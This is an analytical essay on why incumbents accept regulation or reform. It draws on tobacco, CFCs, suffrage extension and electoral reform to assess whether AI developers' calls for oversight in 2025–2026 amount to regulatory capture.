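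The benefits to public health are harder to measure. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it had been falling for decades, and taxes and e-cigarettes also played a part. The FDA has been slow to use its strongest powers, and did not propose a cap on nicotine until January 2025. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a 2009 critique of the Act, had warned that the long list of things for the FDA to consider, such as whether a rule would create demand for contraband, would give the industry grounds for years of lawsuits.

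Critics also feared that FDA regulation would make cigarettes seem safer. According to UCSF (2005), the university where McDaniel and Malone worked, Philip Morris's research had found that 63% of the public thought regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. A law can improve a company's reputation while restraining it, and Philip Morris valued its reputation enough to accept some restraint.

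### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont also went from resisting regulation to supporting it, and the rule it supported worked. The company was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

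*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the company's next 17 years. It first paid for research with other manufacturers, asked regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat. The delay did not save its aerosol business, because consumer goods companies dropped CFCs from their sprays and the federal government then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments did not, so European producers kept selling. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with too many factories. Inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade.

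DuPont's scientists had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but each was too toxic or too expensive. No customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale. When new studies lowered the estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding research on alternatives.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario. Steed also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

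The company had a commercial reason to want CFCs restricted. CFCs now earned little, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Making the substitutes would require difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which few competitors could manage. Buyers could bear the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%. But the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting the cheaper product. The rule also had to be international, since one that applied only in the United States would have let European producers take the business again.

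The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. DuPont accepted the treaty partly to avoid a stricter domestic law. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6% in winter. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

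DuPont has always said that it based its decision on science. It later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily, more than two years before countries agreed to a full phase-out. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* accused it of planning all along to control the market for replacements. The timing partly supports both accounts. The panel's findings explain why the company decided so quickly in 1988, but it had already turned toward substitutes in 1986, when the science was still in dispute and the commercial case was clear. In the 1970s, when it had a growing and valuable product to defend, it had responded to scientific warnings by asking for more research.

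DuPont gained less than it expected. The electronics industry, its most profitable remaining customer for CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. The treaty mainly hurt small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not make the new chemicals. Their losses fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, but DuPont's largest competitors in Europe stood to gain too.

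The treaty nonetheless achieved its purpose. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and scientists have since documented that the ozone layer is healing, as the business school INSEAD (2026) notes in a case study of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that regulators should find and recruit companies that would profit from a good rule, forming what they call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". This is Yandle's alliance from the Baptists' point of view. But the profit motive had existed in some form since the late 1970s and had no effect until the ozone hole made regulation likely.

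### The capture charge against AI developers

Several commentators accused leading AI developers of the same strategy in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for mandatory oversight and a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. In November David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". His argument, quoted in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is the same as in the $20 million example: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks added that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses were building.

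Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, made a different objection. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he agreed that "AI needs guardrails" but argued that it was wrong for a few "market-dominant" companies to set safety standards for the world and also decide how fast the technology advances. He called the arrangement "a cartel by any other name".

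Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission named three firms whose bond ratings it would accept, without publishing criteria for others to meet. The commission later approved four more, but mergers absorbed them all, and 25 years after the original decision there were still only three. These firms, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. The other precedent is a 1985 exemption from European competition law, which carmakers obtained by arguing that only they could judge who was qualified to sell and service complex vehicles.

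Both examples concern control over who checks or serves an industry, so they apply to the FRONTIER Act, under which private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department would judge the largest developers' safety frameworks. If the department licensed only a few bodies and the developers paid them, the rating agencies would be a fair comparison. The examples hardly apply to a law that requires a developer to publish its risk assessments.

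The developers' talks with each other raise similar worries. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate conversations about safety or to waive antitrust law for some of them, and that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) doubts that a cartel would form, because technology executives compete too fiercely and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one.

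The critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez accuses. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, reported Gomez's warning against dependence on foreign AI, which is also an argument for buying from Cohere. Sacks prefers to leave safety to the companies, and is quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* as saying that "this is becoming a panic". His approach would spare small firms the compliance costs, but it would also let the largest developers set their own standards.

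For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, and 13 named advocacy. Their answers do not measure how often capture happens, because they are opinions about risk from a time when few rules for advanced AI existed. They show that an industry can capture policy by keeping regulation weak as well as by asking for more of it.

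### Who would bear the cost

Supporters of regulation have two main replies to Sacks. One is that laws can exempt small firms or ask less of them, as existing ones do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act keep their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model above the law's computation threshold must still publish a report on it and report serious incidents. A company below the threshold has no duties, and most small custom models use far less computation than that. Because the largest developers bear the full cost, the law slightly raises their costs relative to those of their smallest rivals. It is less clear whether companies that modify a frontier model are exempt, since SB 53 counts the computation used to train the original.

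Thresholds help middle-sized challengers less. If compliance cost $20 million, a developer that had just reached $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of its revenue, 40 times the share paid by a company earning $20 billion. Such a developer is also a more serious competitor than a start-up. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue, for whom the same compliance cost would be at most 0.4% of revenue. Gomez appears to accept the principle, since Cohere had earlier told the US Senate that duties should be proportional to a developer's scale and sophistication.

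A law that exempts small developers to avoid capture may leave some of the danger unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Nichols (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter in July 2026 supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same worry makes Anthropic's motives hard to judge, because its refusal to sign is equally consistent with wanting to hold back cheap competitors and with fearing what people might do with such models.

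The other reply is that the requested duties would mostly burden the companies asking for them. An audit costs the same whatever the size of the business, but a delay costs a larger business more. Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a year to a leading developer's revenue, and a compulsory wait delays it by 75 days. The developer would lose about $410 million in revenue, roughly twenty times the compliance bill in the earlier example. If the wait applied only to the strongest models, competitors would also get 75 days to catch up. A firm that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to propose this.

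This reply is strong against Sacks's point about fixed costs but weaker against the charge of a cartel. If every serious competitor also has to wait, the leader stays ahead. Mills reports that some commentators argue agreements to slow down would fall hardest on small challengers that depend on moving quickly. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing very quickly. A rule can cost a leader a great deal this year and still protect it from being overtaken. How well it does so depends on whom the rule binds and for how long, which the developers' general statements don't specify.

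Unlike DuPont, a developer that accepts a delay does not have a more expensive substitute ready to sell. Its likely gains are closer to those of Philip Morris, which wanted a better reputation, a predictable regulator and protection from the states. Philip Morris's lobbyists revealed their top priority by refusing to give up one clause. For AI developers, the obvious clause to check is preemption. A developer that mainly wanted protection from the states would likely lose interest in the FRONTIER Act once the November version left stronger state laws in place.

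## Outside pressure: incumbents concede when refusal would cost more

Philip Morris and DuPont both accepted regulation partly because they expected something worse if they resisted. A company has reason to agree if it thinks refusing would leave it worse off, even if it expects no gain over its present situation. Many historians and economists also explain the spread of the right to vote as a concession by people who feared losing much more.

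### The price of refusing

Suppose an incumbent would lose 20 by conceding and would have a 30% chance of losing 100 by refusing. Refusing would then lose it 30 on average, so it should concede. If the chance is only 10%, refusing would lose it 10 on average, so it should hold out. At 20%, the expected losses are equal.

The concession also has to remove the threat. If it only lowers the chance of losing 100 from 30% to 15%, the incumbent gives up 20 to avoid an expected loss of 15. People who want a concession must therefore be able to hurt the incumbent if it refuses and leave it alone if it agrees, because an incumbent has no reason to concede to a crowd that would riot either way.

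### Why a promise is not enough

During the 19th century, small elites in much of Europe extended the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites did this to prevent revolution. But the threat of revolution alone doesn't explain why they shared the vote, since they could have handed out money instead.

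Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed the elite's promises to keep redistributing income. The poor can threaten revolution only at certain moments, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, and once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to go on paying. Extending the vote solves this problem because it changes who sets taxes in later, quieter years, and they assume that nobody can take it back.

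In a hypothetical society, four people in five are poor. A poor person earns 50 a year and a rich person 300. Taxes can't rise above 40%, because a higher rate would drive people to move their work out of the taxed economy. If the poor could vote, they would set the tax at 40% and share the proceeds equally, leaving each poor person with 70 and each rich person with 220. A revolution would give the poor everything but destroy about half of the economy, so each poor person would have 60 a year and the rich would have nothing.

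The elite would most like to keep power and share out the tax only in years when revolution threatens. Poor people would then get 70 in those years and 50 in all the others. They have to compare this offer with a steady 60 after a revolution. If they value each year at 90% of the one before, the result depends on how often they will be able to make the threat:

| Chance of a revolutionary threat in any year | Value of the elite's offer to a poor person, per year | Response |
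|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8 | Revolt |
| 30% | 57.4 | Revolt |
| 60% | 62.8 | Accept |
| 90% | 68.2 | Accept |

The break-even point is about 44%. Below it, the elite can't keep the peace even by paying the full 70 this year, so it extends the vote. Doing so costs each rich person 80 a year but lets them keep the other 220. Above it, the poor can rely on being dangerous again soon, so they accept the payments and the elite keeps power.

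The model therefore implies that a well-organised opposition makes lasting reform less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and built a welfare state in the 19th century, while Britain and France extended the vote. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, points out that Germany had already introduced broad male suffrage when it unified, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that those votes counted for little. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Germany's insurance programmes redistributed very little money. The German case is therefore weak support for the theory's most distinctive claim.

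### Britain in 1832

Britain's Great Reform Act fits the general idea better. In November 1830, days after becoming prime minister, the Whig leader Earl Grey told the House of Lords that he meant to act on the principle of "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". His bill would move seats from nearly empty boroughs to the new industrial cities and give the vote to more owners and tenants of property. The rival Tories opposed it.

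That autumn and winter, farm labourers rioted across much of rural England in what became known as the Swing riots. The violence peaked between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won in 1831, allowing for how each constituency had voted before.

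Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the pro-reform share, so a constituency with 12 riots nearby gave reformers about five points more than a constituency with one. On this estimate, the riots alone would have raised the average pro-reform share from 42.9% in 1830 to 48.1% in 1831, when the actual share was 56.6%. Aidt and Franck describe this effect as about half of the increase, but by their figures it is closer to two fifths. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large.

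Riots might have broken out in places already turning toward reform. To address this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread along the main roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began. They predicted the number of riots near each constituency from the walking time from Sevenoaks, which has no obvious connection with local politics. They also checked that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before the worst of them. Riots more than 50 km away had no clear effect on the vote in 1831, which suggests that people reacted to violence they had seen themselves.

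Members of Parliament seem to have been less frightened than their voters. In March 1831, before the second election, the House of Commons had approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied how each MP voted and found that petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than violence. Urban riots had some influence, but rural riots had none. MPs were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats, as seat maximisation would predict. Because the bill passed by a single vote, each of these influences was large enough to decide the result.

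The two findings are compatible because most MPs did not live in the constituencies they represented. The Swing riots frightened nearby voters and landowners, who then chose different MPs. A threat can therefore lead to reform by getting incumbents replaced as well as by changing their minds.

The reform still didn't give the vote to the people who had rioted. It enlarged the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and farm labourers remained excluded. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a partial extension like this is useless because a poor majority still cannot set the taxes. They suggest adding a middle class to the model, which would fit some historians' view that Grey wanted to win over the middle classes before they joined a revolution.

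Party advantage does not explain the next British reform well. In 1867 the Conservatives, whose support was mainly rural, raised the number of voters by 145% in the boroughs and only 45% in the counties, and they lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson think the Conservatives were trying to limit their losses. Both parties thought reform was inevitable after the Hyde Park riots of 1866, and by writing the law themselves the Conservatives kept more county seats than the Liberals would have left them. Switzerland's dominant parties did much the same when they drafted the details of proportional representation.

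### Evidence from other countries

Przeworski tested the theory on worldwide data going back to the first representative institutions, using riots, strikes and demonstrations to measure the threat of revolution. He found strong support for the view that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to that threat. Women's suffrage had a different cause. Once poorer men could vote, the parties competing for their support used votes for women to improve their electoral position.

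Unrest at home is an imperfect measure of a threat, because people may also riot when they sense that reform is close. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* avoids this problem by measuring the threat with revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which a government's own plans for reform are unlikely to have caused. Its results for Europe between 1820 and 1938 again strongly supported the threat theory. But a revolution abroad can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and either could lead to reform.

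### Elites who wanted reform anyway

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain the extension of the vote without relying on a threat. They argue that a small electorate served many members of the elite badly, because politicians spent public money on favours for the few voters who decided elections.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. Thirty of the voters might vote either way, so a politician can offer each of them about £33. The same money would pay for a sewer worth £15 to everyone in the town. The 30 prefer the cash, so the politician offers cash and the other 70 get nothing. If 900 more people get the vote, and 300 of the 1,000 voters might now vote either way, the cash comes to little more than £3 each, so the politician offers the sewer instead. The 70 original voters who would have got nothing are better off.

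British public spending changed in roughly this way. Local governments' share of all government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Relief for the poor fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. If the elite had extended the vote to promise redistribution, we would expect relief to have risen. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that taxes rose from about 8% of national income in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, but that increase came long after the first reform.

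The timing is also a problem for Lizzeri and Persico's argument that disease in the growing cities made public works more valuable and so made reform more attractive. Cholera, the most frightening of these diseases, reached England in the autumn of 1831, after voters had already elected a parliament to pass the bill. General urban squalor was older and may have mattered. Lizzeri and Persico call their model complementary to the threat theory, and it probably is, because a threat is more likely to succeed if many incumbents would lose little by giving in.

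### Threats against two upper houses

The House of Lords blocked the Great Reform Act in 1831. After more unrest in May 1832, King William IV promised to create as many new lords as Prime Minister Grey needed to pass it. The Tory lords gave way only then, because the new lords would have ended their majority, and the bill became law.

A Liberal government used the same threat in 1911. The Conservative-dominated Lords had rejected its budget in 1909. After two general elections, the Liberals proposed to end the Lords' power to reject money bills and to replace their veto over most other bills with a power to delay them, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*. This was a serious loss for the Conservative lords, but if they refused, the King could create enough Liberal lords to pass the bill anyway, and they would lose their majority as well as their veto.

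The Spectator's *The Second Reading of the Parliament Bill* (1911) reported that by early June the Conservative leaders thought the bill with new peers would be far worse than the bill alone. On 20 July the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told them that the King had agreed to create the peers, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *On This Day*. PoliticsHome describes talk of 300 to 400 new peers, whom the government planned to introduce six an hour. Conservatives who wanted to fight on called those who did not "the Judas group".

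During the final debate in August, Lord Morley read out a statement for the government that the King would create enough peers to outvote any possible combination of the bill's opponents, as The Spectator (1911) recorded. Another speaker in the debate said he could not see how any member still doubted it, according to Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament. The bill passed by 131 votes to 114, with the support of 37 Conservative peers and 13 bishops. Although the threat was credible and well publicised, the bill would have failed if nine of its supporters had voted the other way.

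State legislatures originally chose U.S. senators. The House of Representatives passed several resolutions for direct election in the 1890s, but the Senate would not vote on them, according to the National Archives. The states then turned to a part of the Constitution that nobody had used, which requires Congress to call a convention to propose amendments if two thirds of the states apply for one. In its 1907 application, Louisiana complained that Congress had failed to act. Senators had reason to prefer writing an amendment themselves, since they could not control a convention.

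The Senate approved what became the Seventeenth Amendment in 1911. Annenberg Classroom reports that 31 of the required 32 states had applied for a constitutional convention by then, but it is less clear how close the states were to forcing one. The country had 46 states, so 31 applications would have been enough. The National Constitution Center more cautiously reports that 31 legislatures passed resolutions between 1890 and 1905, but some only asked Congress for an amendment or proposed a conference with other states.

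Senators also had less to lose. By 1911 at least 29 states were choosing their Senate candidates in party primaries or general elections. A senator who had already won a popular vote had little reason to fear another, so the growing number of such senators may have mattered as much as the threat of a convention.

### The pressure on AI developers

The clearest concession by a frontier developer under outside pressure came in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to block the plan. A long fight would have been expensive because investors had made part of their funding depend on the restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

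The two attorneys general let OpenAI's revised restructuring plan go ahead in October 2025. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published allow a safety committee of the nonprofit's board to halt the release of a model. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account well. The states' leverage was greatest before the restructuring, so a promise to be careful would have given them little assurance afterwards. They asked instead for a change in who could decide. But the committee's members are OpenAI's own directors, so this falls short of binding oversight by an outside body.

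Federal pressure came suddenly in June 2026. After the Commerce Department's export order of 12 June, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In an October analysis, the legal publication *Lawfare* called the result a de facto licensing system.

Many technology executives had supported President Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, summarises a Politico report of 27 June in which executives at frontier companies called his ad hoc approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. They now wanted a formal framework.

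The earlier arithmetic shows why. Suppose a developer faces a 30% chance each year of an order that would cost it 100. A statute would cost it 20 a year but cut that chance to 5% by requiring evidence and a hearing. The developer would pay 25 a year on average with the statute and 30 without it. However, the administration that issued the orders was not asking for a statute. A law that restricted the government would satisfy executives who wanted relief from arbitrary orders, even if it placed few duties on them, so a call for "rules" here is weak evidence that a company accepts oversight.

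State lawsuits put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI. *Tech Policy Press* reported in October 2026 that eight attorneys general had sued the company on the 14th of that month, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The lawsuits concern harm to individual users, while the FRONTIER Act concerns catastrophic risk. OpenAI could accept the Act and still face all of the lawsuits, so they give it little reason to accept.

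On 3 September, Bores and colleagues, the legislators who sponsored the three state laws on frontier AI, had already asked developers to negotiate a shared framework for pacing that outsiders could verify. They said the companies were moving faster than governments could act, and they wanted the framework in addition to legislation. They did not threaten any particular law if the companies refused. Developers could reasonably suspect that legislators who had passed one set of laws might pass another, but that possibility is much vaguer than a King's promise to create peers.

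The November 2026 elections made a federal law more likely by giving Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks that voters showed they are "unhappy about AI" and that some Republicans may now cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

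### Did the calls for a statute follow the pressure?

The order of events allows some explanations and rules out others:

| Date | Pressure on developers | Public positions of developers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Congress is considering its first AI laws | Sam Altman asks senators for an agency to license powerful models |
| May 2025 | The new administration favours light regulation | Altman tells senators that compulsory approval before release would be disastrous |
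| September 2025 | California is about to enact SB 53 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Export order against Anthropic; limits on GPT-5.6 | Executives tell Politico that they want a formal framework |
| September 2026 | State legislators ask for a pacing framework | Dario Amodei calls for mandatory oversight and slower development; Altman agrees |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Amodei sets out principles for a federal law |

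OpenAI's record matches the threat theory quite closely. Altman supported licensing when regulation seemed to be coming, opposed compulsory approval when that prospect had receded, and returned to supporting oversight after the government showed that it could restrict a release without a statute. But the models also became far more capable between 2025 and 2026, and serious incidents made the risks harder to dismiss. Either could have changed Altman's mind without any pressure from Washington.

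Anthropic's support for regulation can't have begun with the June export order, since it had endorsed SB 53 nine months earlier. But it asked for much stronger regulation after the order. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information, while Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposed letting the government block a model's release or training. He wanted officials to follow a clear procedure "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which sounds like a response to the export order. But a company that only wanted protection from such orders would have asked for the procedure without the new powers. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to have nearly the same access as employees, which no official had demanded of Anthropic.

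The midterms came too late to explain the September calls, although executives may have expected the result. The vote could explain why Amodei published detailed principles four weeks later. A developer that expects a stricter law once a new president takes office in January 2029 has a reason to settle for a milder one before then. Philip Morris's executives made a similar calculation about Congress in 2001. If a developer instead expects the veto to hold and public anger to fade, it has a reason to wait, or to offer voluntary commitments it can drop later.

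## Shocks: reform after scandal, failure or accident

Incumbents who can outlast public anger usually keep their rules, so the timing of that anger matters. On one view, reform results mostly from single events. A corruption scandal, an accident or an election that the party with fewer votes wins discredits the old rules, and incumbents then accept a change they would have blocked a year earlier.

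### Reform from above and from below

Electoral reform needs no shock when politicians who already have the power to change the system decide that a new one would serve them. Renwick (2010) describes such reforms in *Elite majority imposition*. Examples are Japan in 1947, France in 1951, Italy in 1953, France in 1985 and 1986, and Italy in 2005.

Renwick contrasts them with reforms that come from an interaction between politicians and the public. After a crisis, a minority of politicians takes up reform. They can't win in parliament, so they appeal directly to voters, who pressure the other politicians until they eventually give in for fear of losing their seats. This type covers New Zealand and Italy in 1993 and Japan in 1994, the three reforms that the pursuit of power explains badly. Renwick's later survey, *Electoral Reform in Europe since 1945*, finds that public opinion has tended to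 matter more over time.

The political scientist Matthew Shugart argued that an electoral system is vulnerable to reform if it is extreme, for example because it regularly gives one party all the power on a minority of the votes or makes candidates of the same party compete against each other. A visible failure can then set off reform. Renwick checked this theory against the six major reforms since 1980 and found that it fits the three cases above and France in 1985, but not France in 1986 or Italy in 2005. Extremeness can't explain the timing, though, because Japan had used its system almost continuously since 1925 before reforming it.

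### New Zealand: two bad elections and a careless promise

New Zealand used plurality rule, and the Labour and National parties took nearly every seat. *Ingredients Conducive to Successful (and Lasting) Electoral Reform* (Nagel, 2014) reports that smaller parties averaged 13.5% of the vote but won 0.6% of the seats between 1954 and 1990. In 1978 and again in 1981, Labour won more votes than National, but National won more seats and stayed in power. Labour had huge majorities in the cities and in the four seats reserved for Maori voters, and its surplus votes there won it no extra seats.

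Labour therefore promised a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, and set one up after it won the 1984 election. The minister in charge, Geoffrey Palmer, was a law professor who cared more about constitutional reform than about winning re-election. He chose five independent people. Four had no earlier commitment to proportional representation, and one had defended plurality rule in a book published a year before.

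In late 1986 the commission recommended mixed-member proportional representation, the system used in Germany, and a referendum on adopting it. Each voter has one vote for a local MP and one for a party, and extra seats bring each party's total into line with its share of the party vote. Most Labour leaders had expected a milder proposal, and they held no referendum during their two terms.

Prime Minister David Lange nevertheless promised a referendum in a televised debate during the 1987 campaign, when asked by Phil Saxby, a leader of the poorly funded Electoral Reform Coalition. The promise went against his briefing notes, his own preference and the wishes of Labour's MPs, and his colleagues forced him to back down. National did not want reform either, but it attacked Labour for breaking the promise, and in the 1990 election both parties promised to let voters decide. Polls showed opinion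 evenly divided, so both parties probably thought the old system would survive.

By then voters were angry about the economy. Since 1984, Labour and then National had deregulated and privatised much of it without campaigning on these policies. Unemployment was high, real wages were falling and there was almost no growth. Many voters blamed plurality rule for letting a single party impose all this with less than half the vote. In the first referendum, in 1992, 84.5% of voters rejected plurality rule, and 70.5% chose the commission's system from four alternatives. Nagel suspects that the government offered four to divide the reformers, although Renwick doubts this. If that was the plan, it failed because reformers had already united behind the commission's proposal.

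The binding vote in November 1993 was much closer, at 54% to 46%. The economy was improving, and a campaign funded mostly by business had far outspent the reformers. A neutral public information programme, which cost more than both campaigns combined, helped voters resist misleading advertising.

The legal route also mattered. Parliament could change the electoral law only with a 75% majority, but a simple majority of voters could also change it. At the last minute, opponents proposed requiring a majority of all registered electors. Under that rule, reform with 54% support would have needed a turnout of about 93%. Palmer and the National prime minister, Jim Bolger, helped defeat the proposal.

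The two lopsided elections gave Labour a reason to reconsider the electoral system, but they were not enough to make its leaders accept the commission's proposal. Anger over the economic slump later led voters to back reform. Without the commission's proposal and Lange's promise, angry voters would probably have voted the government out and left the electoral system unchanged.

### Italy: a scandal reaches a campaign already under way

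Italy's proportional system produced short-lived governments, but they always included the Christian Democrats and their partners. Voters could write in the names of candidates, and so few did that small blocks of votes could decide who won a seat. Sakamoto (1999) notes in *Explaining Electoral Reform* that this pushed politicians to compete with others in their own party by doing favours for constituents, and critics blamed it for corruption.

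Campaigners, including the dissident Christian Democrat Mario Segni, began pressing for referendums in 1990. Italians can call a referendum by petition, but only to repeal a law or part of one, so the campaigners proposed a deletion that would change how senators were elected. Under the Senate's electoral law, a candidate won a district outright only with 65% of the vote, which rarely happened, and parties shared the remaining seats in proportion to their votes. If voters deleted the 65% condition, the leading candidate in each district would win. The Constitutional Court accepted that voters could use a repeal to show what they wanted instead.

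In February 1992, magistrates in Milan arrested a Socialist official for taking a bribe. Their investigation, known as Clean Hands, soon reached the leaders of the governing parties. In a referendum in April 1993, about 83% of voters supported the change to the Senate's electoral law. Parliament then had to legislate, and it adopted a similar mixed system for the lower house, in which about three quarters of the seats went to the leading candidate in each district.

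The scandal turned a technical question into a vote on the whole political class. It also left the governing parties too disorganised to defend themselves. Some Christian Democrats had at first thought single-member districts would help them, but the Lombard League, a new protest party, was taking their votes and made any new system look dangerous. Sakamoto argues that the governing parties could have avoided the referendum by writing a reform themselves, but they could not decide what was in their interest. The end of the Cold War weakened them further, since voters no longer needed them as a barrier against communism.

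The campaign began about two years before the arrests, so the scandal cannot have started it. But the scandal probably explains the size of the victory and why the parties did not resist.

### Japan: the governing party splits

Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had governed for decades under a system in which each district elected between two and six members and each voter had one vote. A large party had to run several candidates in the same district. These candidates could not compete on policy because they shared a platform, so they competed with favours and expensive personal organisations. After the Recruit bribery scandal of 1988 and two later scandals, reformers blamed the electoral system for the corruption.

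Some of these reformers were junior LDP politicians who could not raise enough money because their seniors had already used up the usual donors. A dozen of them formed a study group in 1988 and proposed a mixture of single-member and proportional seats. The LDP government put forward such a system in 1991 and purely single-member districts in 1993. Both failed because many LDP members and the opposition parties were against them.

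Public opinion does not explain why Japan's third attempt at electoral reform succeeded. In a newspaper poll of May 1993, 80% of respondents wanted political reform, but only 16% considered changing the electoral system a priority. In September, after every major party had accepted the new system, 53% still had no opinion of it. Voters also had no referendum through which they could impose a change.

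The decisive event was a split in the LDP. In June 1993 a group led by Ichiro Ozawa, who wanted two strong parties to alternate in power, voted with the opposition to bring down the government. Ozawa's group and other LDP members left to form new parties. The July election gave no side a majority of the 511 seats:

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| LDP, including ten independents who joined it | 233 |
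| Five opposition parties, including Ozawa's | 215 |
| Japan New Party and Harbinger | 48 |

The two small parties could put either side in power. They demanded a mixed electoral system in return for their support, and both sides accepted immediately, although each had opposed such a system before. The small parties chose the opposition, and the new coalition passed the law early in 1994. It provided for 300 single-member seats and 200 proportional ones. The failed proposal of 1991 was similar, with 300 and 171, so a new idea can't explain the change.

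Japan fits Renwick's second type least well. Voters did not punish the LDP much, since it had 222 seats after the split and won 223 in the election that followed, before independents joined it. The reform did not hurt it much either. It won 48% of the seats with about 36% of the vote in 1996, the first election under the new rules. The scandals gave dissatisfied LDP politicians a cause, and the split gave the other parties a chance at office. To govern immediately, those parties then passed a system that could weaken them in the long run.

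### Shocks that changed nothing

Sakamoto acknowledges studying only successful reforms, which makes it easy to overrate what they have in common. Japan had been through many corruption scandals before 1988, and voters had re-elected most of the politicians involved. *How electoral reform happens*, by the American advocacy group Protect Democracy, notes that the political establishment had lost legitimacy in all three countries, but adds that it is hard to show voters that bad results come from the electoral system.

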